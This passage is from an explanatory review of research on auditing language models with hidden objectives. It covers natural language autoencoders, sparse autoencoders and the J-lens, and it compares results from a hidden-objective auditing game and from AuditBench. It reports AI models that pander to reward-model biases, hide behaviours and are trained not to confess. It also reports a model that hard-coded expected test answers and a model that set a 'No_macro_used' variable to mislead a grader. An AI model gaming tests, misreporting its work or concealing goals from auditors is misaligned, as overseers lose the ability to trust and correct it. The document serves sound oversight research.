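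Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a language model given the full input would probably score highly on the quantitative tests they used to track NLA training. But they used the tests to compare NLAs with each other, and a text-only control matters less for that. They also point out that asking a model about a transcript afterwards lets it draw conclusions it had not drawn at the time, and relies on its honesty. So even if a text-only reader correctly identifies a scenario as staged, that does not show that the model had noticed.

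This distinction matters to an investigator who wants to know what the model represented, because that requires evidence from inside the model. An investigator who only wants to know whether code contains a planted bug can use whichever method finds the bug most often. Li and colleagues suggest building tests from inputs on which the target and the reader would give different answers, so that a reader relying on its own knowledge would be wrong.

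### Finding a hidden objective

In the investigator comparison, someone else had already written the claims. In a harder test, investigators receive a flawed model and have to discover the flaw themselves. Marks and colleagues ran this test with human teams, using the model that secretly panders to the supposed biases of reward models. Three of the four teams found the hidden objective.

The result is encouraging for auditing as a whole, but it doesn't show how much reading activations contributed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that success in earlier work on this task depended crucially on access to the model's training data. That data included a fictional Oxford paper describing 52 biases, and searching the data for "reward model" can lead almost directly to it. An overseer of a real model may have no such document to find.

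Bricken and colleagues later replaced the human teams with automated agents, which can repeat an audit many times. Their agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the flawed model's training data, but not with one trained on text without the documents about the Oxford paper. This may be because the first SAE worked as a complicated way to search the training data.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained an SAE and an NLA on generic text and gave them to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it didn't know about the original game. The agent could also talk to the flawed model. To win, the agent had to establish that the model knew its odd behaviours exploited documented biases, so noticing that the model adds chocolate to recipes was not enough.

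Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that without access to training data, the agent won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. This comparison has the kind of control that the six-transcript test lacks, and is the clearest evidence here that reading activations can help an investigator who doesn't know the flaw. In a typical successful audit, the agent got the model to display one of its quirks, applied the NLA across the response, and found descriptions that mentioned known reward-model biases.

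The improvement is large in relative terms, but the agent still failed in at least 85% of audits. Automated audits can be repeated, and if the attempts were independent, ten attempts would include at least one success 72% to 80% of the time. The overseer would still have to recognise the correct report among the wrong ones.

The agent did not know what the flaw was, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used knowledge of it to choose the NLA's layer. They trained the NLA just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained at a later layer often mentioned individual quirks but didn't mention reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. The researchers had also extended the scoring rules so that evidence from inside the model could count towards a win. This was reasonable, since the earlier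 rules undervalued such evidence, but it gives agents with an NLA another way to win.

The NLA began as a copy of the flawed model, so it may have started with information about the Oxford paper. Li and colleagues' results suggest that some descriptions could come from that information instead of from the activation being read. Either source would expose the hidden objective to an auditor, but the difference matters to a researcher asking whether the NLA describes activations faithfully.

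NLAs mainly helped agents connect quirks to their common cause, and did not significantly increase the number of individual quirks that agents found. When agents could search only the pretraining text, which contained the fictional paper, they did well without the NLA, and adding it gave no further benefit.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Finding out which tools work in general requires more than one flawed model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers taught each behaviour in two ways, with documents that describe it or conversations that demonstrate it, and then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways. The stronger method of preventing confessions also used actual confessions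 as examples of what not to do.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one other tool. At the end, the investigator made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran the investigator 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

| What the investigator had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
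| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat and automated prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat and automated user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and automated text completion | 58.0% |

The three best tools don't read activations. The first, prefilling, makes the model begin its answer with chosen words. The second asks the model to write the next user message, which can expose what its training conversations were about. The third gives the model plain text to continue, outside the chat format. For all three, a helper model wrote many varied inputs and returned the results. When the investigator had to write the inputs itself, the same techniques did no better than chatting with the model.

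The tools that use the model's internals helped on some models and hurt on others. On models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They barely changed it on models trained on conversations and given the same weaker training. On models given the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. The logit lens and SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model.

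Some of the difference may come from how the researchers tuned the tools, which they developed using 12 of the models, all with the weaker training against confession. Their most favourable SAE example comes from one of these models, which was sceptical of regulation only when discussing AI. Investigators found that behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with the SAE. The gain is large, but a model that wasn't used to tune the tool would be a better test. Automated prefilling and text completion each succeeded in 15 runs on the same model.

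AuditBench did not include the J-lens. The most similar method, the logit lens, is usually worse at recovering unspoken concepts, so the J-lens might have done better. However, the tools' failures suggest that better recovery would not be enough.

### From evidence to a correct conclusion

Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools using quick tests, similar to recovery tests, that checked whether the output contained useful information about the hidden behaviour. Tools that passed often failed to help the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations for it.

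Investigators often didn't use their tools, or used them badly. In two-thirds of the runs that offered manual text completion, the investigator never called it. With manual prefilling, the investigator tended to choose openings that the model would probably have written anyway. A lens that prints its readouts automatically wouldn't need to be called, but the investigator would still have to choose revealing prompts.

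Some tools also distracted investigators from better ideas. In one condition, they received summaries of conversations in which another agent had looked for bad behaviour. Investigators who read the summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as those with chat alone. Half of them tested ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that investigators with chat alone almost never considered. Overall, the success rate fell from 35.5% with chat alone to 30.9% in this condition. Stray words in a lens readout could distract investigators in the same way.

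Finally, investigators had trouble turning relevant evidence into the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The SAE showed closely related features, about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigators asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Another model became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. Summaries described this directly, but investigators interpreted it as flattery.

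The last explanation points to an important difference between AuditBench and the six-transcript comparison. An investigator given the claim that the model planned to end a line with "rabbit" only has to look for supporting evidence, whereas one given a list containing "rabbit", "habit" and "carrot" first has to think of the claim. The J-lens's good scores on four transcripts therefore provide little evidence about how often an investigator would arrive at the right claims unaided.

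Haiku 4.5 is a fairly small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow as agents improve. The effect on the value of a lens is hard to predict, because a stronger investigator would interpret readouts better but also infer more from conversations, which would raise the baseline.

AuditBench also favours tools because it can't measure how often they lead an investigator to accuse a model with no hidden behaviour. Every target model has a hidden behaviour, and the score doesn't penalise the investigator for nine wrong guesses.

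### The dispute over practical worth

Supporters think these tools are already useful because they suggest explanations an investigator might never have considered. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the Russian transcript as an example. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages, and nobody knew why. NLA descriptions suggested the model had become fixated on the user's supposed native language. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples, and they found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had not.

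The example is persuasive because the investigation found a cause that people could inspect without the NLA. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it hard to imagine a question for a supervised tool that would have produced the same observation. But a researcher with no readouts might also have searched the training data for mismatched languages. One successful case doesn't show how much time the NLA saved, or how many other descriptions led to no finding.

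Anthropic reports using NLAs in the pre-release audits of Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. In one Mythos example, the instructions prohibited macros, but the model used one and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model regarded the variable as a way to mislead a grader. A reader could tell from the code alone that the variable was inaccurate, so the NLA added evidence about why the model set it that way. Anthropic built both the model and the tool, so an audit by an outside group would be stronger evidence of practical value.

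Gurnee and colleagues make a more modest case for the J-lens. They acknowledge that there were few transcripts and that the answer key may be unreliable, but consider the results notable because the lens is simple and takes little compute. An NLA generates about 500 tokens to describe one activation, so applying it to every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens. A J-lens could cover such a transcript with much less compute, even if each readout contained less detail. Dehaene and colleagues go further and call reading the contents of the J-space crucial for aligning models with ethical behaviour.

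The more sceptical researchers still see potential in reading activations. Li and colleagues call it potentially promising, but warn that careless use of methods that describe activations may create an illusion of interpretability, because a fluent, correct description can come from the tool's own knowledge rather than from the activations. Sheshadri and colleagues find that internal tools can complement ordinary prompting on some models, but raw readouts are too long and noisy for agents to use directly. On their evidence, an overseer with limited time should automate the prompting techniques first.

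Supporters and sceptics disagree largely about which comparison matters. Supporters point to cases where a readout suggested a good hypothesis, while the controlled studies test whether the investigator could have reached the answer more easily without it. The strongest evidence for supporters is the hidden-objective game, in which agents with an NLA won several times as often as agents without one. Sceptics can best cite AuditBench, where prompting techniques found more of the hidden behaviours than the readouts did.

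So far, the evidence doesn't show that reading activations helps most when a model hides its behaviour well, even though an overseer can't rely on such a model's answers. On the AuditBench models that investigators found hardest, which learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession, no tool of any kind beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.
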